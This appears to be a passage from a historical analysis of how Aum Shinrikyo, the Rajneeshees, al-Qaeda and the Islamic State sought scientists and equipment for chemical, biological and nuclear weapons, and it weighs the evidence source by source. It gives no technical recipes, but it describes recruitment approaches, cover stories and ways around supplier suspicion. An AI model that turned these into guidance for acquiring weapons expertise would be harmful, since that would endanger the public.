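Lobov met Asahara in Japan in February 1992. The next month Asahara flew to Moscow on a chartered airliner with 300 followers. There he met Lobov again, as well as Vice President Alexander Rutskoi and Ruslan Khasbulatov, the speaker of parliament.

Press reports claimed that Aum paid Lobov between $500,000 and $100 million, a range so wide that the claim is little more than a rumour. All the officials denied helping Aum. Lobov admitted the meetings but said that Aum took advantage of his "charitable nature", and that neither the foreign ministry nor the intelligence service had warned him. His explanation is self-serving but not absurd, because at the time Aum had not yet made any sarin and presented itself as a wealthy religious group offering aid.

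The contacts were useful to Aum whether or not it paid for them. Izvestiya's *The House That Aum Built* (2000) reports that Lobov and a ministry official set up a Russian-Japanese university that provided visas for Aum's visitors, and that members toured several research institutes in Moscow. Whether Aum paid will probably remain unknown. The Moscow Times' *Aum's Secret Patrons* reports that when Russian prosecutors reopened their investigation about three years after the subway attack, most of the evidence was gone and the suspects had left the country.

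The Russian Ministry of Justice registered Aum as a religious organisation in June 1992. Aum bought an hour a day on the state radio station Mayak, reportedly for $800,000 a year. *Aum doctor details cult's entry into Russia* (The Japan Times, 1997) reports that Ikuo Hayashi told a court that broadcasting and publishing in Russia cost so much that Aum could no longer give its followers their usual vegetables, rice and seaweed. They ate dietary supplements, cookies and noodles instead.

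Aum got thousands of followers in return. A committee of the Duma, Russia's lower house of parliament, counted 35,000 in Russia, including 5,500 full-time "monks". It also reported 18,000 followers in Japan, far more than the 10,000 or so that most other sources give, so its Russian figure may be too high as well. Many of the Russians were university students. One Russian newspaper claimed to have seen application forms on which they chose from 24 subjects they might want to pursue, with physics, chemistry and biology as the top three.

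The Senate staff visited the Kurchatov Institute, Russia's leading nuclear research centre, and confirmed that one of its employees was still an Aum member. They did not establish that the employee had given Aum anything. The institute employed thousands of people, and the member's job may have been unrelated to weapons.

### What Aum could buy

Hayakawa visited Russia 21 times between 1992 and 1995 and spent a total of 180 days there. He helped buy a Soviet-designed Mi-17 helicopter, which reached Japan in 1994. According to the Senate staff's chronology, Aum smuggled it in, but according to their chapter on Russia, it went through customs. Hayakawa invited Russian engineers to Japan to teach members how to maintain the helicopter. Another senior member learned to fly helicopters in Florida.

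Aum also planned to make as many as 1,000 copies of a Russian assault rifle. More than 100 members worked on the project, and they reportedly finished one rifle. Hayakawa's notes included the question "how much is a nuclear warhead?" and several prices, but the staff could not tell whether he had ever discussed this with a seller.

In the autumn of 1994, Aum wanted to restart its sarin factory after the accident that July. Joyu, who led the Russian branch, tried to recruit an experienced chemical engineer in Russia but failed, even though conditions there were very favorable. The Soviet Union had employed many chemical weapons specialists, and economic collapse had left scientists badly paid. Aum also had money, friends in government and more followers in Russia than in Japan.

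Hiring an engineer, however, was harder than buying a helicopter. A flying instructor or a mechanic could do the job without knowing what Aum planned and regard it as ordinary work, but anyone repairing the factory had to know what it was supposed to make. An outside engineer could then have gone to the police or demanded more money. Aum would have had little power to stop him, because he would not have shared the Japanese insiders' beliefs or their guilt.

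Aum could have tried to convert an engineer first, but this would have been slow, as it had been with the scientists in Japan. Its Russian recruits were mostly students, who had not yet gained the industrial experience the factory needed.

Joyu's failed search is some evidence against the idea that a rich group can simply hire the expertise its believers lack. The Japanese government estimated Aum's assets at about $1 billion, yet the sarin it used came from Tsuchiya's laboratory. But one failed search is weak evidence that nobody can buy such expertise. Joyu was not a chemist and may have looked in the wrong places. A government could also offer an engineer a legal job, a proper laboratory and a patriotic reason for the work, none of which Aum had.

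### Suppliers who asked questions

Aum did better with specialists who thought they were doing normal business. When it wanted a remote property in Western Australia in 1993, it hired a local estate agent and later a consulting geologist. That September, Australian customs officers seized chemicals from the luggage of Asahara's party, and a court fined Endo and Nakagawa for carrying dangerous goods on an aircraft. According to the Senate staff, Aum then had the agent and the geologist buy replacements from wholesalers, partly in the name of the agent's company. Both were Australian citizens with ordinary businesses, so their orders looked less unusual than orders from foreign visitors would have. There is no evidence that either knew what Aum was.

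Some American companies were more cautious. In August 1993 Aum asked the Zygo Corporation in Connecticut for a laser instrument costing about $100,000. Zygo became suspicious and contacted the export licensing authorities, and the sale fell through. In March 1995 Aum offered cash for a $450,000 industrial laser from Hobart Laser Products in California and wanted it immediately. Hobart's staff asked Murai what he planned to do with it, but he would not tell them. They also said the machine would take weeks or months to build. The subway attack ended the negotiations.

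Neither company knew that Aum had murdered people. Their staff asked what the customer wanted an expensive machine for, as technical salespeople routinely do, and Aum had no convincing answer. Such questions did not always stop a sale, and Aum bought other American goods. But a supplier could lose interest or call the authorities at any point, while the Mitsubishi researcher, if he was a believer, had already accepted that Aum's purposes were good.

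### The software contracts of 2000

In early 2000, five years after the subway attack, Japanese police disclosed that software companies linked to Aum had written programs for about ten government bodies and more than 80 companies. The clients included the Defence Agency, which then ran Japan's military, and the telephone company NTT. Aum had by then lost most of its members and had just renamed itself Aleph. Computer businesses were among its main sources of income.

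Almost none of the clients could have known that Aum-linked companies were working for them. A government body would give a contract to an established company, which passed part of the work to a smaller one, which might pass it on again. The Aum-linked companies were subcontractors at the end of this chain, so their names did not appear in the client's agreement. Most of the companies in between also seem to have been unaware that the programmers were Aum believers.

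The Defence Agency postponed the introduction of a new computer system when it found out about Aum's involvement. The Tokyo police had bought a system for tracking 150 of their vehicles, some of them unmarked, and its developers turned out to be Aum followers, who had received confidential data on 115 of the vehicles. Aum had also burgled the same force's office for licence records in 1994.

No sabotage or attack using the data came to light, but investigators worried that the programmers might have left backdoors, which are hard to rule out in a large program. Money is a simpler explanation for the contracts than espionage. Aum needed income because it owed compensation to thousands of victims, and its companies could charge less than competitors because renunciates worked for little or no pay.

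## The Rajneeshee poisonings of 1984

In 1984, followers of Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh, an Indian spiritual teacher, made 751 people ill in the small town of The Dalles, Oregon, by contaminating restaurant salad bars with salmonella, a common cause of food poisoning. They hoped to win a county election by keeping other voters at home. The group used a nurse and a clinic it already had, whereas Aum looked for a chemical engineer in Russia ten years later. *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack* calls the poisonings the largest bioterrorist attack in American history.

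Carus (1998), in *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes*, a survey for the US National Defense University, worked out who did what, mostly from statements that former members gave investigators in 1985. The most important witness was the commune's mayor, Krishna Deva (legal name David Berry Knapp), who had taken part in the poisonings and had reason to please the prosecutors. The leaders later pleaded guilty, so they never contested his account of the poisonings at a trial. Laboratory evidence supports the outline of his account, but his word is the only evidence for many private conversations.

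### A commune and a county election

Rajneesh already had an international following when he moved from Pune, India, to the United States in 1981. His chief lieutenant, Ma Anand Sheela, bought a 64,000-acre ranch in Wasco County, Oregon, a rural area of about 20,000 people. His followers, mostly North Americans and Europeans, built a town there called Rajneeshpuram, with its own hospital, shopping mall and police force. The Oregon Encyclopedia puts its population at roughly 7,000 within two years, including part-time residents, while *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack* gives about 2,500 permanent residents.

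Oregon law restricted building on farmland. To get round it, followers moved into the nearby town of Antelope in 1982, outvoted the residents and renamed the town Rajneesh. Carus calls this the turning point in relations with the neighbours, because it offended many people who had cared little about the group before. By early 1984, federal officials were investigating sham marriages among the followers, and Oregon's attorney general was questioning the legal status of Rajneeshpuram. The commune also needed permits from Wasco County's three elected commissioners, two of whom were hostile and up for re-election that November.

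According to Krishna Deva, Sheela first considered large-scale voter fraud but decided that investigators would uncover it too easily. She settled on two other plans. Under a program called Share-A-Home, the commune would bring in homeless people from cities around the country and register them to vote. Her helpers would also make people in The Dalles, the county's largest town, too ill to go to the polls.

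*The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack* estimates that the commune could have gathered about 5,500 votes, against 14,000 from other residents. Even if everyone on Sheela's side had voted, her helpers would have had to stop more than 8,500 other residents from voting, over ten times as many people as fell ill. On 10 October the county clerk, Sue Proffitt, who had been poisoned herself, stopped registering new voters. Pacific University's *Takeovers, Poisonings and the 1984 Election* describes the salad-bar poisonings as a trial run, and reports that the leaders withdrew their candidates and dropped their plan to poison more people in November.

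### A nurse, a clinic and about a dozen people

According to Carus, about a dozen people took part in the plots. At least eleven helped with the planning and at least eight spread the bacteria. No more than four worked in the laboratory, and some of them may not have known what the work was for.

Sheela gave the job to Ma Anand Puja, a nurse born in the Philippines and raised in California. Puja had worked in cancer clinics in Asia before she heard Rajneesh speak and joined him in 1979. By the following spring she was running the health centre at his Indian commune, and in Oregon she had complete authority over the clinic and the pharmacy. She had belonged to the group for about five years by the time of the poisonings, and there is no sign that anyone recruited her with such a plan in mind.

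Other members thought Puja owed her position more to her loyalty to Sheela than to her ability. Many disliked and feared her, and some nicknamed her after Josef Mengele, the Nazi concentration camp doctor. She was not a microbiologist, and apparently learned what she needed from the clinic's laboratory technician, Parambodhi, who was also a follower. Sheela therefore had all the skills she needed among people who already took her orders.

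The clinic provided excellent cover because it treated the commune's residents and there were lawful reasons for its state-licensed laboratory to handle bacteria. Puja's purchases were legal and attracted no attention, whereas Aum's attempts to buy lasers made American suppliers suspicious. Most of her staff never learned of the project.

Puja could also ask medical questions without seeming odd. She told one of the commune's doctors that she needed to know how enemies might poison its members, and asked what would make people ill without killing them. The doctor, who apparently believed her, helped without knowing her real purpose. Nine years later, Murai gave Tsuchiya much the same reason when he asked him to study chemical weapons.

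The clinic also gave Puja access to victims. In the summer of 1984, she poisoned Rajneesh's personal physician, whom Sheela regarded as a rival, during his treatment there. He barely survived.

On 29 August the three county commissioners visited the commune. The two who were hostile to it fell ill, and one of them, William Hulse, spent four days in hospital. The restaurant poisonings began in early September. About 45 of the 751 victims needed hospital treatment, but nobody died. Other attempts, at the county courthouse and on the town's water supply, had no known victims. Krishna Deva recalled Sheela telling Puja that she had done a good job and that it was too bad she had not made more people sick.

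### Objections inside the group

Parambodhi objected at first because the bacteria were dangerous, but he obeyed when Puja insisted. Krishna Deva, who later contaminated food at a restaurant himself, objected when Sheela and Puja discussed ordering a more dangerous organism in the clinic's name, because investigators might trace the order. Sheela told him not to be so paranoid. As far as he knew, nobody carried out that plan. Most of the objections that Danzig and colleagues recorded among Aum's leaders were similarly practical.

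One member, Alma Peralta, came closer to refusing. Puja sent her alone to contaminate food at schools and nursing homes. Peralta told a grand jury in 1990 that she had visited several of them, thrown the material away in the street and falsely told the leaders that she had used it. Her motives are unclear. She said she was thankful that the staff had watched her closely, which suggests that she might otherwise have gone through with it. She also admitted trying to infect an elderly man at a political meeting. But she could deceive the leaders because she was alone, whereas Asahara sent people in groups to commit murder.

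Sheela ran the commune much as she liked. Rajneesh lived in seclusion and met her privately every day, and anyone who opposed her risked expulsion. To justify the poisonings, she told one helper that a single enlightened master mattered more than a thousand unenlightened people. Krishna Deva also testified that Sheela claimed to have discussed the plan with Rajneesh. She said he had told her that it was best not to hurt people, but not to worry if a few died.

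This is weak evidence against Rajneesh. It reached investigators second-hand, and Sheela could have invented his approval to win over doubters. She also played them a tape on which he seemed to approve of whatever was necessary to preserve his vision. Satya Bharti Franklin, a former member, later wrote that Sheela had his recorded talks edited until he seemed to say what she wanted. Sheela's husband at the time, John Shelfer, remembered her asking Rajneesh broad questions and treating the answers as permission for whatever she had in mind. If Shelfer was right, Rajneesh could have approved something without knowing what it was.

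### Why investigators blamed food handlers

The first people reported symptoms on 9 September, and local doctors identified salmonella within four days. On 25 September the authorities closed every salad bar in The Dalles, and the federal Centers for Disease Control joined the investigation. Török and colleagues gave the investigators' account in *A Large Community Outbreak of Salmonellosis Caused by Intentional Contamination of Restaurant Salad Bars* (1997). Cases came in two waves, the second from 19 September to 10 October. Most infections came from ten of the town's 36 restaurants, and laboratory tests suggested a single source.

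In November 1984 investigators concluded that restaurant workers had handled food improperly. This was a reasonable first guess, because Salmonella outbreaks are common, workers at the affected restaurants had fallen ill before most of the customers, and nobody had made a threat or claimed responsibility. Carus found that nearly all bioterrorists try to keep their attacks secret, because the plan often depends on people taking the disease for a natural one. Sheela had good reason to stay silent, since voters would have turned against her if they had known about the attack.

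But the official explanation did not fit all the evidence. Takeaway customers and guests at private banquets stayed well, although their food came from the same kitchens. The contaminated foods also differed between restaurants. It was hard to see how careless workers at one restaurant could have caused outbreaks at ten.

Some residents were suspicious long before investigators were. HeraldNet's *Bioterror attack haunts town* reports that in the months after the outbreak many feared that the group would poison the water or spread the AIDS virus. On 28 February 1985 Oregon congressman James Weaver gave a speech in the House of Representatives called "The Town That Was Poisoned". He pointed out that the commune had a well-equipped laboratory and that two commissioners had fallen ill after visiting it.

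Weaver was right, but his evidence was circumstantial, and critics accused him of prejudice. The New Republic's *Bhagwan's Final Year* quotes an Associated Press report that called his speech "rambling and incoherent". Krishna Deva, who knew Weaver's accusation was true, responded by threatening that fifteen Oregonians would die for every follower killed in an attack on the group.

### How a split in the leadership exposed the crime

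Sheela's power depended on her access to Rajneesh, and by 1984 she had rivals. His household, which included the physician Puja had poisoned, saw more of him than she did and was forming an alliance with a group of wealthy followers from Hollywood. At the end of October 1984 Rajneesh began to speak in public again after three and a half years of silence, so his followers no longer had to rely on Sheela to learn what he wanted. She spent much of 1985 abroad.

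On 13 September 1985 Sheela told a select group of followers that she was leaving, and complained that Rajneesh cared more about Rolls-Royces and jewellery than about them. She flew to Europe the next day, and other leaders left that weekend. On 16 September Rajneesh called a press conference and accused Sheela and her associates of causing the salmonella outbreak and of plotting to murder his doctor, his dentist and his companion.

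Rajneesh stood to gain by blaming Sheela, since a federal grand jury was investigating the commune's leaders. She denied his accusations in an interview with the German magazine *Stern*. But when the interviewer asked whether she had tried to poison the water in The Dalles, she replied, "The hell with Bhagwan", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Former Top Disciple Calls Guru a Liar*.

The quarrel gave the police access to the commune, which the outbreak had not done. On 2 October they searched the clinic's laboratory and seized bacteria that matched those from the outbreak. Someone had already dismantled Puja's secret laboratory, so the best physical evidence came from the clinic that had hidden the project. Former members began to talk to investigators. Ava Avalos, who admitted contaminating food at three restaurants, did so that month, and Krishna Deva did so in November. *The 1984 Rajneeshee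 Bioterrorism Attack* says that the crime would probably not have been discovered otherwise. Weaver had come close to discovering it seven months earlier, but he could not search the commune.

German police arrested Sheela on 28 October 1985, according to the Oregon History Project (2002). Puja also spent time in a German jail before returning to the United States. In 1986 both women admitted their roles in the poisonings under a plea bargain. The Los Angeles Times' *Ma Sheela Gets 4 1/2 Years for Fraud, Wiretapping* reports that a federal judge sentenced Puja to four and a half years for conspiring to tamper with consumer products, and Sheela to concurrent terms of the same length plus a suspended five-year sentence. That article lists the suspended sentence as the one for product tampering, but the newspaper's later *Ex-Aide to Indian Guru Pleads Guilty to Charges* lists it as the one for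 immigration fraud. The later version is more likely, since it would mean that both women went to prison for the poisonings.

Some accounts give sentences of ten or twenty years, probably because they count those on state charges such as attempted murder. Both women were free by the end of 1988, after little more than three years in custody. UPI's *Guru's ex-aide back in Oregon after prison* (1988) puts Puja's total at nearly 39 months. The authorities deported Sheela, who now said she was innocent and had pleaded guilty only to protect Rajneesh, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The State : Bhagwan Aide Is Deported*. Her claim is hard to believe after what she had said about him in 1985, and it contradicts the members who described acting on her orders.

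Rajneesh pleaded guilty to two immigration offences, paid a $400,000 fine and left the country. Prosecutors never charged him with the poisonings. According to Oxford University Press (2009), seven members were indicted over murder plots and related conspiracies, the last of whom returned from Germany and surrendered in 2005.

### Why a nurse succeeded where Aum failed

A nurse and a laboratory technician had infected hundreds of people, which Aum's virologist never managed to do. The main reason is that Sheela only needed people to be ill for a few days, so a common and rarely fatal organism was enough. Aum wanted to kill on a large scale, which is much harder. Puja's success is therefore weak evidence that she could have done what Endo was trying to do. Her group's attempts to contaminate the water supply failed, and it is very doubtful that they could have worked.

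Oxford University Press suggests that the poisonings were more a criminal attempt to manipulate an election than an act of bioterrorism, which helps to explain why the attackers needed so little expertise. *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack* quotes a US commission's warning that biologists who become terrorists are a greater danger than terrorists who become biologists. Puja, a health worker with a modest scientific background, does not quite fit either description. She already ran a clinic, and her leader gave her a new use for it.

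The two groups also differed in how well they could keep secrets. Nobody had died in The Dalles, so Krishna Deva and Avalos had far less to fear from talking than Aum's killers did. Rajneesh could denounce Sheela because she had run the commune's daily affairs, which let him say she had hidden her actions from him. Asahara had given his orders to groups of followers, who could testify against him if he blamed them.

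## How al-Qaeda and the Islamic State sought scientists

Asahara and Sheela gave their weapons work to people who already followed them. In the spring of 1999 the leaders of al-Qaeda, Osama bin Laden's jihadist organisation, decided they needed a specialist they did not have. They dealt with several scientists over the next two and a half years, but al-Qaeda is not known to have used anything these men made in an attack. The Islamic State, which grew out of al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq, had less need to search because it captured a large city in 2014 and put some of the specialists there to work.

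Much of the evidence about these people comes from interrogations and prison interviews, in which they had strong reasons to play down what they had done.

| Specialist | Training | How the group reached him | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rauf Ahmad | Microbiology | Probably through a search among Pakistani scientists | His captured letters, interrogation |
| Yazid Sufaat | Bachelor of science | A leader of an allied group put him forward | Interrogations, one interview |
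| Mahmood and Majeed | Nuclear science | Their charity worked with the Taliban | Interrogation, documents from the charity's offices |
| Suleiman al-Afari | Disputed | Administrators came to his office | One prison interview, anonymous officials |
| "Ahmed" | Doctorate in medicinal chemistry | Unclear, but he was a follower | One prison interview |

Rauf's letters are the best of this evidence because he wrote them before his arrest. But he was asking for money and may have exaggerated what he could do.

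### Al-Qaeda's search for a microbiologist

After the Taliban fell in 2001, the American journalist Alan Cullison bought two computers in Kabul. The seller claimed they came from the office of Muhammad Atef, the head of al-Qaeda's military committee. In *Revisiting Al-Qa`ida’s Anthrax Program*, Pita and Gunaratna (2009) combine the files from the computers with letters found near Kandahar and their own interviews with intelligence officers.

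On 15 April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, an Egyptian surgeon and bin Laden's deputy, wrote to Atef that "looking for a specialist is the fastest, safest, and cheapest way". He had been reading about biological weapons. He attached a list of books and journal articles and hoped Atef could find someone to obtain them. A message in June proposed looking for qualified people in educational institutions. The budget for the whole program was between $2,000 and $4,000.

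George Tenet, then director of the CIA, later traced al-Qaeda's interest in such weapons to Aum's attack on the Tokyo subway. Zawahiri, however, told Atef that al-Qaeda had noticed these weapons only because its enemies kept saying how much they feared them. Pita and Gunaratna suspect he was thinking of a 1997 television appearance by the American defence secretary, William Cohen. Zawahiri's message is probably the better evidence, because he was writing privately to a colleague and had no obvious reason to mislead him.

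Zawahiri found a specialist in Rauf Ahmad, who worked for a Pakistani government research council. Saud Memon, an al-Qaeda associate, seems to have looked for microbiologists among Pakistani scientists, but it is unclear who first approached Rauf. His profession gave him a reason to visit places where other al-Qaeda members would have stood out. In 1999 he wrote to Zawahiri from Europe about a scientific conference and a visit to a high-security laboratory, apparently in Britain. He also complained that he had too little money.

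In a second letter, Rauf admitted that he had failed to get what he went for. He offered to try another country if Zawahiri sent more money, and he listed the staff that a laboratory would need. Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000 because he was dissatisfied with Rauf's results and attitude. Pita and Gunaratna learned this from members of the intelligence service that had questioned Rauf, so the account is based on interrogation. Pakistan arrested Rauf in December 2001 and released him in 2003 for lack of evidence.

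It is unclear from the letters why Rauf took part. He asked for more money in them, as either a believer without funds or an opportunist with a gullible client would have done. Partly because of these letters, an American commission concluded in 2005 that al-Qaeda's biological program had been further ahead than intelligence agencies had thought. Rauf had by his own account achieved very little, so this conclusion mainly shows how low the earlier estimates were.

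Al-Qaeda may have been willing to spend far more on materials than on people. Harmouch (2026) writes that the group paid $1.5 million for uranium in Sudan in the 1990s and that a test in Cyprus found the uranium genuine. The story comes from a defector who had not seen inside the container and had only heard about the test. If the group did pay that much, the purchase cost several hundred times the budget of its biological program.

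### Yazid Sufaat

Al-Qaeda turned to Jemaah Islamiyah, an allied group in Southeast Asia, to replace Rauf. Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who planned the September 11 attacks, asked the group's operational leader, Hambali, to suggest someone. Hambali proposed Yazid Sufaat, a former captain in the Malaysian army's medical corps who had studied in California.

Sufaat had already proved his loyalty by lodging two of the future hijackers in his flat and taking part in a plot to bomb churches in Indonesia at Christmas 2000. But he had only a bachelor's degree, whereas Rauf was an experienced microbiologist. Al-Qaeda's leaders had been disappointed by a specialist from outside the group, so they now chose a man they trusted. Asahara had made a similar choice when he gave his biological program to Endo.

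Khalid Sheikh Mohammed named Sufaat as the head of the anthrax program in interrogations after his capture in March 2003. The CIA waterboarded Mohammed that month, so his statements are poor evidence on their own. But Sufaat has not disowned the role. After his release from detention, he told the news site Malaysiakini that people called him "the CEO of Anthrax" although he had only a simple degree, while his "students" had doctorates and master's degrees. The reporter thought he seemed almost proud of the title. The claim about his students comes from this one interview and may be a boast, since he seems to have enjoyed his reputation.

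Accounts also differ on when Sufaat started. Pita and Gunaratna write that he took over Rauf's work in Kandahar, but in some American accounts the two men worked separately from 1999, neither aware of the other. Mowatt-Larssen, who led the American government's effort after September 11 to find out what weapons al-Qaeda had, writes in *Al Qaeda Weapons of Mass Destruction Threat* that Zawahiri ran the anthrax project personally and that the leaders kept such work strictly compartmentalised, which would fit the American accounts. This secrecy would have protected the project if one man was caught, but it would also have kept the better-trained Rauf from helping Sufaat.

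According to Tenet, Sufaat spent a week in August 2001 briefing Zawahiri and Hambali on what he presented as a success. Neither man was a microbiologist who could have tested his claim. Endo had also told Aum's leaders that he had succeeded.

The American-led invasion of Afghanistan that October ended the work in Kandahar. Sufaat went to Karachi and then to Indonesia, where he asked a relative of Hambali, one of the movement's leaders, to help restart the program. The relative, who worked in the microbiology division of a research institute, refused. Pita and Gunaratna, who heard this from intelligence officers involved in questioning Sufaat and Hambali, give no reason for the refusal.

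Malaysia arrested Sufaat in December 2001 and held him for almost seven years. He later served further sentences for terrorism offences. The journalist Chew reports that Sufaat left prison in November 2019 and that Malaysia's counterterrorism chief now considers him a "changed man".

### Two nuclear scientists in Kabul

Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood had spent his career in Pakistan's nuclear program before he met bin Laden. Albright and Higgins (2002) report in *Pakistani Nuclear Scientists* that he studied in Britain, worked on uranium enrichment and became chief designer of a reactor that could produce plutonium for bombs. He called Pakistan's nuclear capability "the property of a whole Ummah", the worldwide Muslim community. He also wrote a treatise on doomsday, argued that sunspots had influenced wars and revolutions, and suggested that djinn, spirits made of fire, could solve the energy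 crisis.

Mahmood left government service in 1999. By one account, he resigned in protest because Pakistan seemed willing to sign a treaty banning nuclear tests. By another, officials pushed him out because they worried about his sympathy for the Taliban, who then ruled most of Afghanistan. He told interrogators that a proposed transfer to a desk job had disillusioned him. Chaudhry Abdul Majeed, an expert on nuclear fuels, retired the following year.

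In June 2000 the two men founded a charity, Ummah Tameer-e-Nau, which printed textbooks and was building a flour mill in Afghanistan. It also had plans for roads, farmland and mines, which all needed the Taliban's approval. Mahmood had his own reasons to be in Kabul, so al-Qaeda did not have to seek him out in Pakistan.

Pakistani officials told the *Washington Post* that the men had admitted under interrogation to meeting bin Laden, Zawahiri and two other al-Qaeda officials in Kabul over two or three days in August 2001. By their account, bin Laden said he had, or could get, radiological material from an Uzbek militant group, and the men told him that nobody could make a nuclear weapon from it. They described the rest of the conversation as "academic" and said they had handed over no material or specific plans. Other officials told the newspaper that the two had answered bin Laden's technical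 questions in detail. The White House said Mahmood had explained what facilities a nuclear weapons program would need and what effects the weapons have.

Mahmood's account kept changing. He first denied any nuclear cooperation, and he and Majeed changed their statements only after interrogators confronted them with new information from Kabul. In March 2002 he told a Pakistani newspaper that he had not discussed nuclear weapons with bin Laden. He said he had asked bin Laden for $3 million for projects in Afghanistan, and that bin Laden had refused because his accounts were frozen. Mahmood had also failed about half a dozen lie detector tests and blamed his age and blood pressure. Such tests are unreliable, so his changing story is better evidence that he was hiding something.

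Albright and Higgins think the two men probably did help al-Qaeda. They point out that the charity's projects depended on the Taliban, and indirectly on al-Qaeda, which made requests for help hard to refuse. Mahmood may also have agreed with bin Laden.

The scientists' help seems to have been modest. Pakistani officials argued that a bomb would take dozens of people and millions of dollars, far more than two retired men could provide. The officials had an interest in limiting the embarrassment, but a few days of conversation could hardly have made up for the lack of staff and money. Mahmood's friend Farhatullah Babar believed that Mahmood would have been willing to make a simpler radiological weapon. According to Babar, American interrogators could not prove that the plans had gone much beyond an agreement in principle, and the September 11 attacks ended them. Pakistan detained both scientists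 on 23 October 2001 but decided three months later not to prosecute them, reportedly because a trial could cause further embarrassment and reveal nuclear secrets.

American officials told *USA Today* that the Taliban and al-Qaeda had contacted at least ten Pakistani nuclear scientists in two years. Several accepted but said they would need their government's permission. They may have seen the offer as an ordinary foreign posting, as Pakistani officials described it, or they may have wanted a polite way to refuse. Tenet reported that associates of Abdul Qadeer Khan, who sold Pakistani nuclear technology to several governments, turned al-Qaeda away.

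Mowatt-Larssen offers several reasons why no al-Qaeda attack with such weapons followed. The campaign against the group after 2001 may have destroyed its programs, or its leaders may have refused to settle for anything small. The invasion, which came only two months after the meeting with Mahmood, explains what happened to Sufaat but not Rauf's failure, because Zawahiri had dismissed Rauf the year before. Pita and Gunaratna stress that one specialist would not have been enough anyway. Even the American and Soviet biological programs, which employed large teams from many fields, had to abandon some of their research.

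### A captured university

In June 2014 the Islamic State took Mosul, Iraq's second-largest city, and occupied its university. Unlike al-Qaeda, which had been trying to furnish a laboratory in Kandahar, the Islamic State now had laboratories, equipment and stores of chemicals, according to UNITAD's *ISIL (Da’esh) Chemical and Biological Weapons Program in Iraq*. UNITAD, a United Nations team that collected evidence of the group's crimes for use in court, started investigating the weapons program in May 2020.

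According to UN News' *UN investigative team outlines findings around ISIL chemical weapons use*, the Islamic State's own payroll records show that more than 1,000 fighters worked on producing weapons and ammunition. The committee in charge had a budget of over $1 million a month. Hundreds of people worked on chemical weapons. The group also advertised jobs for scientists and technicians and drew people from the United States, France, Britain and Belgium.

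Most of these people were probably not scientists. UNITAD's head, Christian Ritscher, told the UN Security Council about "small teams" of qualified specialists and called the program "a strategic priority", according to Global Issues' *‘Turning point’ reached for survivors of ISIL crimes in Iraq* (2021). The Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy organisation, reports that his predecessor, Karim Khan, had said Iraqi and foreign scientists and medical professionals took part.

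Payroll records are stronger evidence than a prisoner's memory because clerks kept them to pay people rather than to persuade a court. But UNITAD has published only summaries and gave its full report to Iraq's judiciary in confidence in October 2023, so outsiders can't check how many people on the payroll had scientific training.

### Why specialists worked for the Islamic State

Suleiman al-Afari was an Iraqi government employee when the Islamic State took over. *Rare interview with captured scientist raises alarm over Islamic State chemical weapons program* (Field, 2019) summarises an interview he gave the *Washington Post* years later, when he was on death row in a Kurdish prison. He said that when his government salary stopped arriving, he started showing up at his office, because government jobs "are hard to get". Eventually the Islamic State's administrators came there and assigned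 him to organise supplies and laboratories for making sulfur mustard, a chemical that blisters the skin and lungs.

Al-Afari denied joining out of zeal, and Field mentions no threat against him. By this account, he took the work because he wanted to remain a government employee, and the Islamic State had become the government. He accepted weapons work to keep his career, unlike Aum's scientists, who gave up theirs when they became renunciates.

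Iraqi officials described him differently after American forces captured him in early 2016. In an Associated Press report carried by Military Times (2016), two anonymous intelligence officials called him the head of the chemical weapons unit and said he had specialised in chemical and biological weapons under Saddam Hussein. A later report by Shafaq News, an Iraqi outlet, called him a geologist. He faced execution, so he had reason to present himself as an ordinary clerk, and the officials had reason to make his capture look important. Even if the officials were right about his past, he could have taken the job for the reason he gave. That background would also explain why the administrators chose him.

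A prisoner in Baghdad, whom Shafaq News' *ISIS Chemical-Weapons Expert Speaks* calls Ahmed, was more attached to the Islamic State. He was a follower with a doctorate in medicinal chemistry who said he had worked in the group's laboratory in Mosul, though the interviewers could not confirm everything he told them. He was also frustrated professionally. "I just needed the supplies and a well-equipped lab," he said, adding that Iraq had offered him practically nothing, while the Islamic State was looking for scientists and promised money and equipment.

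Belief probably mattered most for the foreigners. A chemist who left France or Belgium for Mosul risked prison and airstrikes, and could have earned a living more safely at home. But the Islamic State's leaders also offered money. UNITAD found that they approved bonuses for fighters who used chemical weapons, and payments if those fighters died.

Fear must have influenced some residents too, although there is little evidence about individuals. UNITAD found that the group tested poisons on prisoners, so a specialist in Mosul had good reason to think that refusing was dangerous. The group may not have needed to threaten anyone directly. Al-Afari might have accepted the assignment both for the salary and because he was afraid to refuse, and neither he nor anyone else could easily say which reason was decisive.

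UNITAD's factsheet and the UN's account of its briefing do not give the number of specialists who refused or fled. The known cases are therefore mostly people who accepted, as with Danzig's interviews of Aum's leaders, and they cannot show what proportion of Mosul's scientists would have agreed. The Indonesian microbiologist who refused Sufaat lived outside al-Qaeda's control, whereas a scientist in Mosul who did not want to help had to hide his skills, leave the city or risk refusing.

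### What the Islamic State's employees achieved

At the 2023 briefing, UNITAD's Paula Silfverstolpe called the Islamic State's chemical weapons work "the most sophisticated programme developed by non-State actors so far". The group developed at least eight toxic substances but turned only two or three of them into weapons. UNITAD found evidence of at least 13 chemical attacks in Iraq and had unconfirmed reports of 35 more. The best-documented attack was at Taza Khurmatu, a town south of Kirkuk, on 8 March 2016. Two children died, and thousands of people sought treatment.

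Others were less impressed. The former American army chemical officer Dan Kaszeta told the Associated Press that anything "more than a symbolic attack" seemed beyond the group. A Pentagon spokesman said that the group used mustard mainly as an irritant and "something to scare people", according to the Arms Control Association's *Iraqi Forces Take Chemical Weapons Site* (2017). In a report published the day after the attack on Taza Khurmatu, Iraq's defence minister wrongly said that the group's chemical attacks had caused no casualties, in an effort to reassure his soldiers. But al-Afari also doubted that the weapons had ever been very dangerous, and said their purpose was to create horror.

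Silfverstolpe's description fits the size and organisation of the Islamic State's program better than the quality of its chemistry. With hundreds of workers and a university, the group made mustard, which armies had used in the First World War. Aum's factory never worked, but Tsuchiya and a few assistants made a nerve agent, which is far deadlier. The Islamic State could, however, use mustard repeatedly alongside its ordinary forces, which Aum could not have done.

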